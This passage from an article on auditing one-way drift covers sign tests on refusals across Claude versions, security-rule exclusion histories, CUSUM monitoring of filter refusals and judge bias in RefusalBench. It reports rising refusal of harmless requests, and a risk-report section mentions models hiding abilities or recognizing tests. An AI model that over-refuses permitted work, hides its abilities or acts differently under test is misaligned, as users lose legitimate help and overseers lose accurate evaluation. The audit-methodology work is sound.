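Some quantities move on random input even without a limit, as entropy did in the unclipped runs, so the auditor needs a second set of runs with the limit off. Even then, the test shows only that the limit can cause drift, and real input may contain a stronger cause.

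### 3. Compare versions on identical cases

The auditor gives the old and new versions the same cases, ignores every case where the result stayed the same, and counts the changes in each direction. If changes were equally likely either way, the chance that all *n* of them would go the same way is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 23 of the prompts in *RefusalBench* changed from an answer to a refusal and none changed back, which gives

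$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{23} \approx 0.00000024$$

or about 2 in 10 million. Statisticians call this an exact sign test.

The calculation treats the 23 prompts as independent coin tosses, but if one change to a shared filter moved them all, they count as a single toss. The prompts belong to seven kinds of task, so the result depends heavily on what the auditor counts as an independent change.

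| Unit of counting | Towards refusal | Towards an answer | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each attempt at a prompt | 112 | 1 | 2 × 10⁻³² |
| Each prompt | 23 | 0 | 2 in 10 million |
| Each kind of task | 7 | 0 | 1.6% |
| One change to a shared filter | 1 | 0 | 100% |

All four rows describe the same event. Refusals became more common, but the last row gives no reason to expect the next change to increase them again.

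Weidener and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared Anthropic's models with other developers' models. They estimated that the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's. The 95 percent range was 15 to 30 when they allowed for similarities between answers to the same prompt, and 6 to 78 when they allowed for similarities between answers from the same model. They think the wider range better reflects the uncertainty in the estimate.

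On the same benchmark, three attempts changed from an answer to a refusal between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and three changed the other way, so this comparison shows no drift.

A poor choice of cases can decide the result in advance. If the old version answered every case, the audit can only detect that the new one is stricter. Conversely, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused all 47 dual-use prompts, so those prompts could only have revealed a looser filter.

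### 4. Compare additions with removals

To audit a list of rules or exemptions, the auditor needs its full edit history, which gives the ratio of additions to removals. For exclusions in the SigmaHQ security rules, the ratio was 5.4 to 1. A young list can have a ratio this high even if maintainers prune it well. Suppose they add 100 entries a year and remove a tenth of those already there. After five years they will have added 500 and removed about 90, a ratio of 5.5 to 1, but the list will eventually level off at 1,000 entries.

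The share of existing entries that maintainers remove each year is a better measure, especially when the auditor calculates it by entry age, because a list keeps growing if maintainers leave old entries alone. If the whole collection is growing, the auditor should also track exclusions per rule. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted an edit as narrowing a rule only if the rule's exclusions grew and its coverage didn't grow enough to compensate.

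The additions can be hard to find. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran first looked for changes in the structure of the rules. Among the cases they inspected, most of the apparent narrowing was maintenance, such as the removal of outdated syntax. Structural comparison also missed 31 percent of the real narrowing, because maintainers can add a value to an existing list without changing the rule's structure. In November 2021, for example, a maintainer made a one-line edit that added a Windows program called taskhostw.exe to the exclusions in a rule that detects password theft from memory.

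An auditor can also miss entries that have moved elsewhere. Since August 2024, Sigma's format has allowed maintainers to keep exclusions in separate filter files, which may not appear in the history of the rules themselves.

### 5. Switch off one side of the limit

This test gives the clearest evidence of cause. The auditor copies the system in its current state and runs it four times on the same input, once with both bounds, once with each bound alone and once with neither.

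In the earlier example, a quantity rises by 3 a quarter of the time and otherwise falls by 1, with changes capped at 1 in both directions. Removing the cap on falls makes no difference, because no fall exceeds 1. Removing the cap on rises ends the drift, so that cap causes all of it.

Park and colleagues did this with the two sides of clipping for a single update. In a longer run, the four copies gradually diverge and start producing different inputs for themselves. The comparison then includes the effects of those inputs, which is useful for studying drift. But chance differences grow too, so the auditor needs many runs.

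Removing a bound may make the system unstable, as it did in some training runs without clipping. Loosening it slightly is safer and still shows the direction of the bound's effect. An operator who can't risk loosening a live safety filter can run a looser version in the background and record its decisions without applying them. The operator can then see which requests the looser version would allow, but not how people would respond to the answers.

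### 6. Relax the limit and see whether the system returns

If the system moves back after the auditor relaxes the limit, a restoring force exists and the limit was holding it away from its usual position. If it stays where it is, the limit may have caused the displacement, but nothing is pulling the system back. If it keeps moving at the same rate, something else is causing the movement.

The capped walk with a 5 percent pull settled at about −5. With the cap removed, its average position would move halfway back to zero about every 14 steps. But a single walk fluctuates with a standard deviation of 3.2, so the return is easy to miss. Averaging 25 runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.6.

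Some systems stay displaced after the limit is relaxed, even if the limit caused the whole displacement. Suppose clipping has helped reduce the probability of a good alternative answer to one in a million. The model will hardly ever produce that answer, so training has almost no chance to reward it, whatever the new bounds are. Before concluding that the limit had no effect, the auditor should relax it early in training in one copy of the model and late in another.

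### 7. Monitor with a cumulative-sum chart

Slow drift can stay within the normal range every week and still add up. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations from a fixed baseline μ and ignores those smaller than an allowance *k*. It keeps one sum for upward movement and another for downward movement:

$$U_t = \max(0,\ U_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k)$$

$$D_t = \max(0,\ D_{t-1} + \mu - k - x_t)$$

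Here *x* is the week's measurement. The auditor investigates when either sum passes an alarm level.

Suppose an auditor sends the same 200 harmless requests to a filter every week. When nothing has changed, the filter refuses 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. To detect a lasting shift of 3, the auditor sets *k* to 1.5, half of that shift, and the alarm level to 12.

| Week | Requests refused | Upward sum | Downward sum |
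|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 13 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 14 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 15 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 13 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 15 | 13.0 | 0 |

The alarm comes in week 8, although no single week reached two standard deviations above the baseline. If the weekly figures are independent and roughly normal, these settings detect a lasting shift of 3 after about eight weeks on average and give a false alarm about once every three years.

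The baseline has to stay fixed. If the auditor resets it each quarter to the previous quarter's average, a filter that refuses one more request every six months will seldom set off the alarm, even though its refusals will double in five years.

A second chart should track requests that the filter is supposed to block, because a filter can also become too lax without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post about that report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks. Sending known harmful test requests every week by the same route as real ones might have exposed such a gap much sooner.

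### Check the measuring instrument

An audit's measuring instrument can also be biased in one direction. In *RefusalBench*, three AI judges labeled each answer on a five-step scale from compliance through partial compliance, indirect refusal and direct refusal to no usable response. In the 257 of 12,684 attempts where all three judges chose different labels, the benchmark recorded the most restrictive one.

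Weidener and colleagues report that 256 of the 257 cases ended up with one of the three most restrictive labels. They conclude that the judges disagreed about the type of refusal, not about whether the model had refused. But the tie rule makes that result almost inevitable, because it always picks the most restrictive label, and any three different labels on a five-step scale must include at least one of the three most restrictive.

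Ties can have added at most 257 refusals overall, or 2 percentage points. On dual-use prompts, which had 143 of the ties, they can account for at most 3.4 points of the 41.8 percent refusal rate. If the middle label were recorded instead, three of the ten possible combinations would count as answers. If all ten were equally common, this would remove about 77 refusals, or 0.6 points. The tie rule probably had little to do with the jump at Opus 4.7, because most refusals by Anthropic's models in the rerun with different instructions came from a filter, and those replies don't go to the judges.

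The definition of a refusal can matter more. The benchmark gives three definitions: its methods section counts direct refusals and unusable responses, its results count direct and indirect refusals, and its supplement says the main count includes all three categories. The overall refusal rate is 30 or 31 percent under all three definitions, but for GPT-5.4 Mini on dual-use prompts it is 31, 42 or 46 percent, depending on the definition. A new definition in a later edition could therefore look like a large shift in the model.

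Comparing how often each judge uses each label is an easy way to find problems with a judge. One judge in the rerun, Writer's Palmyra X5 model, was plainly faulty. It labeled 58 percent of the answers unusable, compared with 17 and 10.5 percent for the other two. The researchers found long technical answers among those it had labeled unusable, and left that label out of their refusal count for the rerun.

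A high rate of agreement can hide a one-sided error. For the 15 openly harmful prompts, the benchmark used a program that searches for typical refusal phrases. On a test sample of 150, the program's labels matched the judges' 97.3 percent of the time, but all four mismatches were hedged refusals that it missed. If a new model hedged more, the program would count fewer refusals even if the model refused just as often.

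To check whether the measuring instrument is itself biased, an auditor can have people label a random sample without knowing which version produced each item, then count the instrument's errors in each direction. For an edit history, the auditor would check additions and removals separately. Suppose maintainers made 100 of each, and a program finds 90 percent of the additions but only 45 percent of the removals. It will report two additions for every removal, which looks like a ratchet even though the edits were balanced.

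### Could the audit have found the opposite?

A reassuring audit result is weak evidence of low risk if the audit would probably have given the same result when the risk was high. Suppose an auditor thinks high and low risk are equally likely, and uses an evaluation that finds no problem 90 percent of the time when the risk is low and 70 percent of the time when it is high. If the evaluation finds no problem, the probability that the risk is low rises only from 50 to 56 percent. If the evaluation missed a high risk only 5 percent of the time, the same result would raise that probability to 95 percent.

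In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, assessed this estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed with it as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

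Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists four of its own limitations. For example, the models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, or may recognize more often that they are being tested. All four would make the true risk higher than the estimate, so Anthropic's account of the uncertainty is one-sided.

An instrument can also reach the top of its scale. According to the ai.rud.is post, the models had saturated Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, scoring too high for the tests to register further improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

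Publication can also introduce bias. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. A company has more reason to block bad news than good, so a veto can act as a one-sided filter on what the public learns. Anthropic made no redactions to that review. For the later review of automated research, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything, so readers could at least learn if something was missing.

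An auditor can test the audit by having someone else make two copies of a filter, one with a slightly stricter threshold and one with a slightly looser one, and then auditing both without knowing which is which. If the audit detects only the stricter threshold, its failure to find laxity in the real system is weak evidence that there is none.

### Paired prompts about politics

Political bias is a useful example because a model could lean either way. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, such as asking for an argument for Democratic or Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful, whether they acknowledged the other side, and whether the tested model refused.

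| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The score measures how evenly a model treats the two sides, but not which side it favors. A model that treats 81 of the 1,350 pairs unevenly would get the same score whether those pairs split 41 to 40, which would suggest no lean, or 60 to 21, which would suggest a clear one. An auditor looking for drift therefore needs to know how the uneven pairs split. Each topic has nine pairs, so one sensitive topic could produce several uneven pairs, much as one filter could block many protein prompts.

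A Claude model graded its own answers and its competitors'. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample as a check, and the two graders agreed on the even-handedness of 92 percent of the pairs of answers. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85 percent. The two AI graders differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request.

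The table makes the comparison between companies look more reliable than it is, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their makers' standing instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic found that such instructions can noticeably change the result. The test also covers mainly American politics, and it looks only at single replies, so it would miss a bias that builds up over a long conversation.

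OpenAI compared its own successive models, which bears more directly on drift. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that OpenAI found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any of its earlier models. This is compatible with GPT-5's lower place in Anthropic's table, since a model can improve on its predecessors and still trail its competitors. But each company tested its own models by its own definition of bias, and Anthropic acknowledges that no agreed definition exists. To track change over time, someone would have to run the same test on every release.

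### What the costs have to decide

All seven tests can show that a system moved, and some can show why, but none can show whether it should have. Suppose an audit finds that a stricter filter blocks 1,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it stops. The change is worthwhile if allowing a harmful request does more than 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. The audit can supply this ratio of blocked requests, but the operator has to estimate the damage separately, as Montazerhodjat and Lo did for drugs.
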